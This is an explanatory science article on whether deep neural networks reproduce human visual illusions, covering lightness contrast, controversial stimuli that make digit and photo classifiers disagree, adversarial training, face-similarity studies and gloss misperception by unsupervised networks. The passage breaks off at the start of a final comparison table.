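# Do Training Objectives or Architectures Make Deep Networks See Like Humans? The Evidence from Visual Illusions

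## What an illusion can reveal about a vision model

A visual illusion is a mismatch between the physical properties of an object or picture and the way people perceive it. Scientists have studied illusions since the nineteenth century because people's mistakes give evidence about how sight works. Since 2012 they have also been able to compare human vision with that of deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. That year, a deep neural network won the leading contest in recognising photographs. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) puts its error rate at 16.4%, against 25.8% for the best program of the year before. The best networks have since reduced the error rate to below 1%.

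A network that recognises photographs as well as people do may still process them quite differently. Researchers test for this by showing networks visual illusions and checking whether the networks make the same errors as people. Some networks do and others don't, and the difference could come from their training objective, their architecture or the images they were trained on.

### Illusions as systematic errors

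A mid-grey square on a black background looks lighter than an identical square on a white background, even though a light meter gives the same reading for both. Blakeslee and McCourt (2015) call this effect simultaneous contrast in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*.

Ward (2019), in *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks*, describes illusions as systematic and persistent distortions rather than random failures. Most people make a systematic error in the same direction and keep making it, which gives a model a consistent pattern to reproduce. If people misjudged the two greys at random, their mistakes would average out and leave only noise. Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, found the same pattern in judgments of shininess. People who rated thousands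 of computer-rendered objects agreed with one another but departed systematically from the true reflectance.

We can call a judgment wrong only by comparing it with a physical fact about the scene, and a patch of grey has more than one such fact. Its reflectance is the share of the light falling on it that it sends back. Its luminance is the light that reaches the eye from it, which is the product of the reflectance and the illumination. Black paint reflects about 5% of the light and white paint about 85%, so black paint under a lamp can have the same luminance as white paint in a shadow seventeen times dimmer. Blakeslee and McCourt point out that when a picture contains a visible shadow, people can report separately how intense a patch looks, how reflective it looks and how strongly it contrasts with its neighbours. Someone who says the white paint in the shadow looks lighter is right about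 reflectance and wrong about luminance. The two grey squares avoid this difficulty because on an evenly lit page they are equal in both.

### A network with two weights

Wichmann and Geirhos describe a deep network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called weights. Each unit combines its weighted inputs, transforms the result and passes it on to other units. Engineers fix the architecture, the plan of units and connections, in advance. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to improve a score called the training objective.

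An invented network, small enough to work out by hand, shows what each ingredient contributes. It takes two numbers from a picture: the luminance *p* of a small patch and the luminance *q* of its surround. It has one output, *y* = *ap* − *bq*, and training sets the weights *a* and *b*. Measure every quantity in doublings, so that 0 means average, +1 twice the average and −1 half of it. Multiplication then becomes addition: *p* = *e* + *r* and *q* = *e* + *s*, where *e* is the illumination that patch and surround share, *r* is the reflectance of the patch and *s* that of the surround. Suppose that in the training images *e*, *r* and *s* vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and that the objective is to bring *y* as close as possible to *r*. The average squared error is

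(*a* − *b*)² + (*a* − 1)² + *b*²

which is smallest, at 1/3, when *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3.

When this network is shown the two grey squares, each patch has *p* = 0, the dark surround has *q* = −1 and the light one has *q* = +1. The outputs are +1/3 and −1/3, or reflectances of 1.26 and 0.79 times the average. The network therefore estimates that the square on the dark surround is 59% more reflective than the identical square on the light one, an error in the same direction as the human one. The training has still worked, since a network that output *p* unchanged would get the two squares right but have three times the average squared error on the training images. In those images, a dim surround often means dim light, and a patch in dim light is more reflective than its luminance suggests. On the printed page, the surround is dim because its paint is dark, so the same weights produce an error.

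Small changes to the set-up weaken, strengthen or abolish the illusion.

| Set-up | *a* | *b* | Ratio between the two equal greys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate reflectance, light varies | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.59 |
| Same, with four times the variance in the light | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1.85 |
| Training images all under constant light | 1 | 0 | 1 (no illusion) |
| Objective changed to reporting the patch's luminance | 1 | 0 | 1 (no illusion) |
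| Architecture without the connection from the surround | 1/2 | 0 | 1 (no illusion) |

Finding that a network lacks an illusion does not by itself show whether the images, the objective or the architecture is responsible. To find out, a researcher has to change one of them and hold the others fixed.

The experimenter also needs a readout, a rule for turning a network's internal activity into a perceptual judgment. Real networks seldom have a single output with an obvious meaning, as the invented network does. *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (Storrs, Anderson and Fleming, 2021) studies networks that condense each image into ten numbers. It finds the flat boundary that best separates glossy from matte images in that ten-dimensional space, and uses an image's distance from the boundary as the network's gloss rating.

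Ward tested whether VGG19, a network trained only to sort photographs into a thousand categories, shares four classic illusions of size and length. Ward gave the network an illusion figure and two plain comparison shapes, and counted as its choice the shape that produced internal activity more like the figure's. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change its apparent length. People judged the line 16% too short with one kind of arrowhead and 22% too long with the other. The network's values were 37% and 5% too short, so they fell in the same order as people's but differed in size. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, people judged a circle 8% too small among large circles and 9% too large among small ones, while the network's values were 49% and 59% too large. Ward suspects that the size of the whole display drove those values, because VGG19 can't be told to attend to the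 middle circle as a person can. But that explanation also predicts Müller-Lyer lines that are too long, and the network's were too short. It is unclear how much of a result like the Ebbinghaus one comes from the network and how much from this method of reading out its choices.

Research in this area repeatedly contrasts discriminative with generative networks, and supervised with unsupervised learning. A discriminative network learns only to map images to labels, such as "glossy" or "7", while a generative network learns to model the images themselves, for instance by compressing and reconstructing each one. In supervised learning, the training set includes the right answer for every image. In unsupervised learning, the network gets only the images, and its objective measures how well it captures their regularities. Discriminative networks are often supervised and generative ones unsupervised,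 as in the comparison by Storrs and colleagues. But training a generative system can also require labels. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, tested a digit recogniser that contains a separate generative model for each digit, so the training images had to be sorted by label first. Unsupervised learning interests researchers who study human vision because it is unclear where a brain would get the labels, as Storrs and colleagues point out for gloss.

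### Why errors separate models that accuracy cannot

If two observers each get a two-way choice right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will still agree on about 98% of the images (0.99² + 0.01²). Perfect agreement is only two points higher, so ordinary images leave almost no room for a difference to show. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore treat matching people's errors on individual images as a much stricter requirement than matching their accuracy.

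Golan and colleagues add that accurate models can agree for different reasons. They imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. Its answers would look human on ordinary photographs, but it would mistake a wolf photographed with a phone for a pet. Such unusual pictures test a model's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to generalise one way and not another when the training data allow both.

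Storrs and colleagues trained unsupervised and supervised networks. A simple classifier could use the internal codes of either kind to tell glossy from matte in new images more than 99% of the time. Twenty people then rated the apparent gloss of 50 other surfaces. On average, the unsupervised networks' values accounted for 84% of the variance in those ratings, compared with 40% for the supervised networks. The two kinds of network also differed in architecture, so the training objective alone may not explain the gap.

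To calculate the weight of such evidence, suppose two surfaces appear side by side. Model A gives a probability of 0.9 that a person will say the left one looks glossier, and model B gives 0.1. Twenty people judge independently, and 16 say "left". The probability of those answers is 0.9¹⁶ × 0.1⁴ under A and 0.1¹⁶ × 0.9⁴ under B. Each "left" answer multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and each "right" answer divides them by 9, so together the answers multiply the odds by 9¹², or about 2.8 × 10¹¹. If both models had given 0.9, the factor would be 1 whatever people answered and however many such images they judged.

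The factor only compares A with B, so A can win even when both models are wrong. If only 12 of the 20 people had said "left", A would still beat B by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, but a model that gave 0.5 to every question would beat A by a factor of about 340. Golan and colleagues computed images to make two networks disagree, and for some of them people's answers fitted neither network. The calculation also assumes that the judgments are independent. Twenty answers from one person judging the same pair repeatedly provide much less evidence than one answer from each of twenty people, because that person's quirks affect every answer. Even a model that predicts people's answers perfectly may arrive at them differently than people do.

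### Why illusions occur

Inverse optics is the theory that vision works backwards from the image to the surfaces and lights that caused it. The image alone isn't enough to identify them because, as Blakeslee and McCourt stress, innumerable pairs of reflectance and illumination multiply to the same luminance. The visual system therefore has to add assumptions. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, explained the two grey squares this way. In his account, people take the square on white to be under stronger light, and because both squares send the eye the same amount of light, they unconsciously infer that the one on white is less reflective. On this view, an illusion occurs when the assumptions are false for the picture.

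A Bayesian theory replaces fixed assumptions with probabilities. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, worked one out for motion. Near a moving edge, only the part of the motion at right angles to the edge is measurable, so each local measurement fits many velocities. They assumed that the measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable velocity, by weighing how well each candidate fits the measurements against how common it is. For a pattern that moves along a single line, their formula reduces to

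estimated speed = true speed × *C* / (*C* + *k*)

where *C* adds up the squared brightness gradients across the image and *k* compares the size of the noise with the spread of speeds that the model expects. With *k* = 1 and *C* = 9, the estimate is 90% of the true speed. Cut the contrast to a third and *C* falls to 1, which brings the estimate down to 50%. People also see faint patterns as slower, and Weiss and colleagues mention that this may be why drivers speed up in fog.

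The same assumptions explain another illusion. A thin, faint rhombus that slides horizontally appears to move diagonally, but a fatter or higher-contrast one appears to move horizontally. The sides of the thin rhombus all slant in nearly the same direction, so when it is faint, measurements of them barely constrain its motion, and the preference for slow speeds shifts the estimate towards the slower, diagonal motion. The model has one adjustable number, and no setting made its estimate more accurate for the thin rhombus than for the fat one. Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence for either assumption, and their simple model does not match in detail how apparent speed falls with contrast. But it replaced several special-purpose rules with one calculation. In a commentary in the same journal issue, the vision scientist Geisler wrote that researchers had typically attributed such illusions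 to imprecise neural mechanisms, and that human vision may be closer to optimal than they had believed.

Theories of the neural mechanism, which are older than the Bayesian models, treat an illusion as a side effect of the circuit. Ernst Mach in 1865, and later Ewald Hering, traced simultaneous contrast to nerve cells that act on their neighbours. Many cells in the retina respond to light at one point and respond less when light also falls around it. A grey square on white therefore produces a weaker signal than the same square on black, without any inference about lighting. Blakeslee and McCourt's modern model of this kind combines filters of many sizes.

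Evidence on lightness is mixed. In the snake illusion, identical grey diamonds look very different on light and dark strips. Redrawing the borders of the strips as smooth waves nearly removes the illusion for most people, even though the immediate surround of every diamond stays the same. This is hard to explain by adjacent regions alone. But simple filtering of the image reproduces some illusions that textbooks present as inferences about shadows.

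The network with two weights fits all of these theories. Its objective is to recover reflectance, as inverse optics requires. If light and paint follow bell curves, its output is also the Bayesian best guess. It subtracts a third of the surround's signal, much as Mach's nerve cells would.

### Why and how

This is not a contradiction, because the theories address different questions. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision in the 1970s, distinguished three levels of explanation, which *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* restates concisely. The computational level describes what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations it uses and the steps that transform them. The implementation level describes the physical parts. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition because addition has the properties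 shoppers and shopkeepers want in a total, such as not depending on the order of the goods. It may add decimal digits from the right and carry. Its parts may be gears or transistors, and replacing one with the other changes neither the sum nor the reason for computing it.

A network's training objective and training images mostly explain why it has an illusion, while its architecture mostly explains how the illusion arises. The invented network subtracts part of the surround because it was trained to estimate reflectance from images in which the light varies. It does so through a direct connection from the surround to the output. Another network might first average the whole scene in a higher layer and send the result back down. If it gave the same answers for every picture, it would have the illusion for the same reason, and only its timing or internal activity would distinguish it from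 the first. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs build a research strategy on this in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*. If a network optimised for a task ends up with a human peculiarity, the task becomes a candidate reason why people have it.

The division is not clean, because an architecture can limit what a network computes as well as how. Without the connection from the surround, no objective can produce the illusion. Learning also fits awkwardly into Marr's scheme, which he devised for systems whose purpose an analyst could work out in advance. *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (Poggio, 2012) updated the scheme after thirty years of change in computation and neuroscience, and gave learning a place in it. In a trained network, the purpose shapes the weights only through the particular images used in training, and training with the same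 objective under constant light produced no illusion.

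## Images made so that two networks disagree

Ordinary images rarely separate accurate networks, so Golan and colleagues made images that two networks classify differently, which they call controversial stimuli. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, a person can't agree with both. They used a simple score to choose the images. Ideally, they would have chosen the images for which they expected people's answers to reduce their uncertainty about the networks most, but for large networks that calculation needs strong assumptions.

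### Scoring a disagreement

In their first experiment the networks recognised handwritten digits. Each network gave ten separate probabilities, one for the presence of each digit, so it could report several digits in an image or none, as a person can. Write A(7) for the probability that network A gives to a 7 being present. If the aim is an image that A classifies as a 7 and B as a 3, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

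min { A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

A(7) and B(3) are high when network A detects a 7 and network B detects a 3. The terms 1 − A(3) and 1 − B(7) are high when A does not detect a 3 and B does not detect a 7.

Suppose that for one image, A gives 0.95 to the 7 and 0.10 to the 3, while B gives 0.88 to the 3 and 0.30 to the 7. The four numbers are 0.95, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70, so the score is the lowest, 0.70. That is just short of 0.75, the lowest score that Golan and colleagues counted as controversial, because B still gives 0.30 to the 7. For an ordinary 7, both networks might give 0.99 to the 7 and 0.01 to the 3, and the score drops to 0.01. Averaging the four numbers would give that image 0.5, even though the networks agree on it.

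A program then uses gradient ascent to search for an image with a high score. It starts with random grey levels for the 784 pixels of a digit image. At each step, it calculates how the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, then shifts all the pixels together in the direction that raises the score. One of the published images took 373 steps. Because the exact minimum depends only on the lowest of the four numbers, the program maximizes a smooth approximation that depends on all four, and brings it closer to the exact minimum over three rounds. If the final score was below 0.85, the search began again from new noise, up to five times. The search can fail altogether, because no image can make two networks disagree if they classify every possible image the same way.

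Another advantage of starting from noise is that any digit a person recognises in the finished image must come from the networks, because the experimenter put none there.

### Nine digit recognisers

Golan and colleagues compared nine models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Six were discriminative networks, including two with recurrent connections and two with adversarial training, which the next part explains. Two were generative. One of these, the Analysis by Synthesis model, has a separate autoencoder for each digit. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. To classify an image, the model searches for the numbers with which each autoencoder best reproduces it, and favours the digit whose autoencoder reproduces it most closely. The other generative model, a kernel density model, compares the image pixel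 by pixel with stored examples of each digit. The ninth model was a version of one of the recurrent networks with a different readout.

Golan and colleagues made 20 controversial images for each of the 36 possible pairs of nine models, 720 in total. Thirty people viewed these and 100 ordinary test digits, and rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. A model's score was the correlation between its 8,200 probabilities and one person's 8,200 ratings, averaged over the 30 people. Because people's ratings differ, no model could reach a score of 1. The highest attainable score is called the noise ceiling, and the researchers estimated its lower bound by predicting each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's.

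The Analysis by Synthesis model scored highest, at 0.70. The ninth model, the kernel density model, and one adversarially trained network scored between 0.62 and 0.64, and the other discriminative networks between 0.52 and 0.59. All nine were significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling. When the search paired two ordinary discriminative networks, people could not recognise most of the images as anything, which is evidence against both networks. When it paired a discriminative network with a generative one, people almost always recognised the generative model's target digit.

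On the 100 ordinary digits, the order reversed. The discriminative networks scored between 0.89 and 0.92, the Analysis by Synthesis model 0.78 and the kernel density model 0.68. The overall ranking therefore depends on the proportion of controversial images, which was 88% in this experiment. When Golan and colleagues resampled their data to simulate other mixtures, the Analysis by Synthesis model led only if the vast majority of images were controversial.

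Golan and colleagues also tested other explanations of its lead. They trained one discriminative network on a set in which four fifths of the images were letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs, all labelled as containing no digit. It still detected digits in images that looked meaningless to people. Ten discriminative networks, one for each digit, did no better than a single one, and neither did classifiers built on a network trained on photographs of objects. But they judged those last two comparisons by looking at the images, without ratings from new observers.

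The ninth model provides a cleaner comparison than any of these. CapsuleNet, one of the recurrent networks, learns to classify digits and also to reconstruct each image from its internal activity for the correct digit. With the usual readout, it scored 0.44 on the controversial images, about the same as a plain discriminative network (0.43), so learning to reconstruct did not by itself make its answers more human. When Golan and colleagues changed the readout of the same trained network to favour the digit whose activity gave the best reconstruction, the score rose to 0.57. Both versions have the same architecture, training objective, training images and weights, so the whole gain comes from the readout.

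### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration that changes a network's answer but not what people see. Small alterations are enough because their effects add up. For example, a unit might sum the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32-pixel photograph after multiplying each by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. Shifting every value by 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, typically moves the total by about 0.17 if the shifts go up and down at random, but by 9.6 if each shift has the same sign as its weight.

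Adversarial training uses such images to train the network. For each training image, a program searches for the alteration that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to make the network more likely to label the altered image correctly. A cap on either the change to each pixel or the total change across the image keeps the alteration small. The architecture stays the same, but the objective changes from low error on each training image to low error on its worst allowed alteration.

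Any controversial image is an adversarial example for at least one of its two networks, since they can't both be right. Someone making an ordinary adversarial example has to assume that people still see the same thing after the image is altered, which is safe only for tiny alterations. Controversial images don't require this assumption, because the experimenter asks people afterwards what they see. Adversarial training also guarantees little for alterations larger than the limit set in training, and it can go wrong even within that limit. Golan and colleagues cite work in which a person turned one digit into another by hand while staying inside the limit, so a network that ignored every change of that size would still report the original digit.

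### Seven classifiers of small photographs

Digits may be a special case because they are simple and people produce them by hand. The second experiment therefore used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. The 21 possible pairs of seven models gave 420 controversial images, and the researchers added 60 ordinary photographs. They ran the experiment twice, each time with new images and 30 new people, and the results were virtually identical. The table gives the average correlations with the 60 people's ratings.

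| Model | Error on ordinary test photographs | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Energy Model (partly generative) | 9.7% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 13.0% | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 18.4% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 4.4% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
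| Recurrent discriminative network | 6.7% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Wide-ResNet (discriminative) | 6.2% | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Kernel density model (generative) | 61.2% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Again, no model reached the noise ceiling. The kernel density model, which had done well on digits, came last, so a generative objective alone doesn't make a model's answers match people's. The human responses may also be skewed, because prompting probably led people to report more objects than they otherwise would have. In trial runs, a minority of participants had given zeros to every artificial image, so the researchers told participants that each image would contain hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise.

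The most informative comparison is between the Joint Energy Model and the Wide-ResNet, which have the same architecture. An ordinary classifier computes one number per category, takes the exponential of each and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Adding the same amount to every number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the classification objective doesn't constrain the overall level of the numbers. The Joint Energy Model uses the sum of the exponentials as a measure of how likely the image is, and its objective rewards a high likelihood for real photographs as well as correct labels. With two categories, for example, the values 2 and 0 give the first category a probability of 0.88, and so do 5 and 3. But the Joint Energy Model rates an image with the values 5 and 3 as about 20 times as likely as one with 2 and 0.

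Golan and colleagues trained the Wide-ResNet with the hybrid's own code, setting the weight of the generative objective to zero. On the controversial images it scored 0.16 and the hybrid scored 0.35, though the two were close on ordinary photographs. The gap could come from the training objective or from a difference at test time. Before classifying an image, the hybrid alters it in 20 small steps that raise its likelihood, while the Wide-ResNet classifies the image as it is. These steps repeatedly send signals back from the output to the image, which resembles a change of architecture more than a change of objective. The seven models did not include a hybrid without these steps, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. CapsuleNet's improvement with a new readout shows that a change made after training can have a large effect.

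The adversarially trained networks also weaken the case for generative training. Their objective is purely discriminative, yet the hybrid's lead over them on the controversial images was not significant. Its overall lead comes from the ordinary photographs, where adversarial training lowers accuracy. The best model on those photographs was the VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Generative training is known to make the hybrid's architecture more robust to adversarial examples, so this robustness may explain the results of both the hybrid and the adversarially trained networks.

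Kriegeskorte, one of the three researchers, draws a stronger conclusion in *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a Zuckerman Institute interview about a 2026 review of the method. He thinks the visual system combines a fast discriminative guess with generative computation, which lets it learn more from less data. The digit results fit that view better than the photograph results do, because adversarially trained networks did not match the best generative model on the controversial digits.

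### Fixing one model while another changes

The idea of building images around the differences between models predates this work. In 2008, Wang and Simoncelli introduced maximum differentiation competition for models that output a single number, such as the perceived quality of a picture. As Golan and colleagues describe it, the method changes one starting image in four ways. Two of the changes raise or lower the first model's number while keeping the second's fixed, and the other two do the reverse. The search for a controversial stimulus instead pushes both models' outputs in opposite directions at once, and it can go far from any natural image.

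The two-weight networks from the previous section give a simple example. One estimated a patch's reflectance as ⅔*p* − ⅓*q*, where *p* is the luminance of the patch and *q* that of its surround, both measured in doublings. The other, trained under more variable light, used 5⁄9*p* − 4⁄9*q*. If the patch's luminance doubles and the surround's quadruples, the first estimate doesn't change, because ⅔ − ⅔ = 0, but the second falls by a third of a doubling, or about 21%. Asking people whether the patch now looks darker therefore tests which network is closer to human perception.

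Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. The same two pictures are metamers for the first network, since it gives both the same output. To make a metamer for a deep network, an experimenter alters an image until the activity it produces in a chosen layer matches that of a natural image. In a feedforward network, every later layer then responds identically to both images, so the network puts them in the same category, though people may not. Feather and colleagues used model metamers in 2023 to compare networks with human vision and hearing, and found that networks and people don't ignore the same differences. Metamers can show this with a single network, whereas controversial stimuli need at least two.

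An experimenter can also search a large collection for images on which the models already disagree, as Storrs and colleagues did with gloss.

### Faces, with the architecture held fixed

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, used a Bayesian method to design a whole set of images together instead of scoring each image separately. They compared six networks that shared the VGG-16 architecture but differed in training objective, training images or both. The networks were trained to classify objects, identify faces, reconstruct faces or recover the settings a graphics program used to draw a face (inverse rendering). Participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged them by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Each network's prediction for a pair was the distance between its internal responses to the two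 faces.

The design treats each network in turn as if it had produced the human answers. It calculates *d*, how much better a second copy of that network predicts those answers than the best rival network does. The copy is trained from different random weights, which discourages images that exploit the quirks of one trained network. A program then adjusts the faces to raise the average of −*e*^(−10*d*) over the six networks. This function gives the most weight to the pairs of networks that would be hardest to distinguish using people's answers. Raising *d* from −0.1 to 0 adds 1.72, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 0.13.

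Thirty people judged each of three sets of faces. No network beat all the others on randomly drawn faces, or on faces chosen to cover an even range of differences. The inverse-rendering network beat all the others on the controversial faces, and did so again on a second controversial set. But this network had an advantage, because the test faces came from the same graphics program that it had learned to invert.

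Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, repeated the comparison with 864 people and more varied faces. When controversial faces from the graphics program were shown at different angles, the networks trained on inverse rendering and on reconstructing real photographs matched people's judgments best. On photorealistic faces from a different generator, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best. Across all conditions, the networks trained on inverse rendering, identification from real photographs and classification of ordinary objects tied for the best match. All were well below the noise ceiling.

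The training images mattered as well as the objective. Networks trained on photographs usually did better than networks trained with the same objective on synthetic faces, in some conditions even when the test faces were synthetic. The reconstruction networks did not do well in all conditions, although they resemble the unsupervised networks that did well on gloss. Guo and colleagues suggest that reconstructing every pixel makes a network encode detail that has little to do with how similar two faces look. Because all six networks share one architecture, their differences can be attributed to objectives and images, but the experiment doesn't show whether their ranking would change with another architecture.

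### One set of stimuli for a whole region of the brain

Controversial stimuli are harder to design for brain recordings, because each recorded site would need its own. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, solved this for hearing. They compared a network trained to recognise spoken words with an adversarially trained version of it. They predicted the functional MRI response at each small site in the auditory cortex by fitting a weighted sum of each network's units. On natural sounds, the two networks predicted the responses about equally well, but their predictions were so similar that the data could hardly have shown which network was better.

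They then synthesised a set of sounds for which the two networks' predictions were uncorrelated at as many sites as possible. Nearly identical sounds could also meet this goal but would test nothing, so the search also pushed each network's predicted responses to vary strongly across sounds, aiming for five times the variance that natural sounds produce. In recordings from six new people, the adversarially trained network predicted responses to these sounds slightly better than it had for natural sounds, while the standard network's accuracy fell to almost zero. This is a clear effect of the training procedure, but the study tested only one pair of networks, and it tested hearing rather than vision.

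*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* describes a similar result for vision. The researchers recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. They altered images in graded steps to strengthen the features that a network predicted would drive a neuron, then showed them to the same monkey the next day. Images altered using an adversarially trained network controlled the neurons' firing precisely, while those altered using a standard network controlled it much more weakly. Alterations made with the adversarially trained network strengthened the contours of objects, such as face-like curves, while those made with the standard network mostly changed textures such as fur.

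## Misjudged gloss

Golan and colleagues had to compute strange images to find cases where networks' judgments differ from people's. For gloss, ordinary surfaces are enough, because people misjudge how shiny they are and make much the same mistakes as one another.

A surface reflects light in two ways. Diffuse reflection scatters light in all directions and carries the colour of the paint. Specular reflection sends it off at the mirror angle and produces highlights, which are small, distorted images of the lamps, windows and sky around the object. Specular reflectance measures how much light a surface reflects specularly, while gloss is the shine that people see. Gloss can differ from specular reflectance because highlights also depend on the object's shape, the lighting and the viewpoint. Morimoto and colleagues point out that a shiny object can look matte in diffuse light, or when it is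 flat and reflects the ground instead of the sun. People less often mistake matte objects for shiny ones, since a material with little specular reflectance seldom produces a strong highlight. But bright paint can look like a highlight, and Prokott and Fleming (2022) write in *Identifying specular highlights* that it remains unclear how people reliably tell highlights from surface markings.

In 2012 Marlow, Kim and Anderson found that three properties of highlights predict how glossy a surface looks: how much of the surface they cover, how strongly they contrast with the rest of it, and how sharp they are. All three can change while the material stays the same.

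### Why bumps look shiny

Ho, Landy and Maloney (2008), in *Conjoint Measurement of Gloss and Surface Texture*, asked people to judge the bumpiness and glossiness of surfaces that varied in both, and modelled how each property affects perception of the other. Bumpier surfaces tend to look glossier than flatter ones of the same material. This is a failure of gloss constancy, the ability to see a material as equally glossy when its shape or lighting changes.

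Some simple geometry suggests a reason. Imagine a glossy sheet under one distant lamp, with a camera directly overhead. If the lamp is 60° away from the overhead direction, the camera sees its reflection only at points where the sheet tilts 30° towards the lamp. A flat sheet has no such points, so it shows no highlight. Now give the sheet random bumps, with slopes that follow a bell curve of spread σ in each direction. The share of the sheet that shows the lamp is proportional to

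(1/σ²) × exp(−*s*²/2σ²)

where *s* is the slope required, here tan 30° or 0.58. With σ = 0.1 there is practically no highlight. Doubling the relief from σ = 0.2 to 0.4 makes the highlights cover 5.7 times the area. Doubling it again to 0.8 cuts the area by 45%, because steep bumps curve so quickly that each highlight shrinks. The material is identical throughout, but an observer who relied on the area of the highlights would see the gloss rise and then fall.

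Real scenes contain many lights, and relief also changes the contrast and sharpness of highlights, so this account is only a sketch. But people's judgments follow both patterns. Storrs and colleagues showed people 20 sequences of surfaces that differed only in relief. Surfaces with deeper relief usually looked glossier, but in 7 sequences perceived gloss peaked at an intermediate depth. The effect also depends on the material and the light. According to *The influence of specular reflectance, albedo and shape on perceived gloss*, bumpiness strongly affects perceived gloss when specular reflectance is low but has little effect when it is high. In *Effects of Shape, Roughness and Gloss on the Perceived Reflectance*, relief made a large difference when the surface lay at 15° to a light from above, and a barely significant one at 30°.

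### Networks trained without gloss labels

Storrs and colleagues tested whether a network that learned only the regularities of images would make these errors. They rendered 10,000 pictures of a bumpy sheet seen from above, half with high specular reflectance and half with low. The depth of the bumps, the colour, the camera position and the lighting varied at random, with six lighting environments that included a beach, a woodland and a church.

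They trained ten copies of an unsupervised network called a PixelVAE on these pictures, each from different random weights. A PixelVAE has two connected streams. One condenses the picture's 49,152 colour values into a code of ten numbers. The other predicts each pixel's colour from that code and the pixels above it and to its left. The training objective is to make the training pictures as probable as possible. Neighbouring pixels already provide most of the local detail, so the code is most useful for properties of the whole picture.

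For comparison, they trained ten copies of a ResNet, a common architecture for image recognition, to label the same pictures as high or low gloss. Each ResNet's second-to-last layer had ten units, like the PixelVAEs' code. Both codes separated glossy from matte almost perfectly, but the lighting environment could be identified much better from the PixelVAEs' code than from the ResNets'.

True specular reflectance accounted for 73% of the variance in people's gloss ratings of 50 new surfaces. The PixelVAEs predicted the ratings better, accounting for 84%, while the ResNets accounted for only 40%. Storrs and colleagues also used the PixelVAEs to generate new pictures, moving the models' internal code step by step towards its glossy or matte side. When 20 people sorted these pictures by gloss, their order closely followed the steps.

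In the sequences that varied only in relief, people compared every pair of the seven surfaces and chose the glossier one. The PixelVAEs had a median R² of 0.71 and correctly predicted whether gloss would keep rising in 18 of the 20 sequences. The ResNets had a median R² of −1.45.

A negative R² may look like a mistake, but it follows from the definition:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

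A straight line fitted to the data can do no worse than the average, so its R² cannot fall below 0. Storrs and colleagues did not fit the networks' predictions to people's choices, so those predictions could do worse than the average and give a negative R². Suppose people choose the seven surfaces, from flattest to bumpiest, in 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of their comparisons. The squared deviations from the average of 50% add up to 0.28. A model that rates all seven as equally glossy predicts 50% each time, so its squared errors also add up to 0.28 and its R² is 0. A model that predicts the reverse order, from 80% down to 20%, has squared errors adding up to 1.12 and an R² of −3. A reversed trend a little over half as steep as people's gives about −1.45. An observer with perfect gloss constancy would score 0, so the ResNets did worse than that. Relief also biased their gloss predictions,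 but in most sequences the bias was opposite to people's.

The size of the gap is partly due to the choice of sequences. Like Golan and colleagues with their controversial stimuli, Storrs and colleagues favoured sequences on which the two kinds of network differed most, choosing from 400 they had rendered. They picked half by eye, partly for failures of constancy they could see themselves, which may have favoured the network closer to human vision. They chose the other half automatically, based on the pattern the PixelVAEs predicted. Neither choice used the participants' answers, so the PixelVAEs could still have failed to predict them.

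Another test used 40 pairs of surfaces of the same material, chosen so that the PixelVAEs' predictions ranged from good constancy to poor. The PixelVAEs' predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.70, and those of a ResNet trained with labels to recognise objects in ordinary photographs at 0.64. Learning with labels can therefore match people's errors fairly well if the labels are about something other than gloss and the images are more varied.

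### Did the objective or the architecture make the difference?

Three further comparisons help, to varying degrees, to separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
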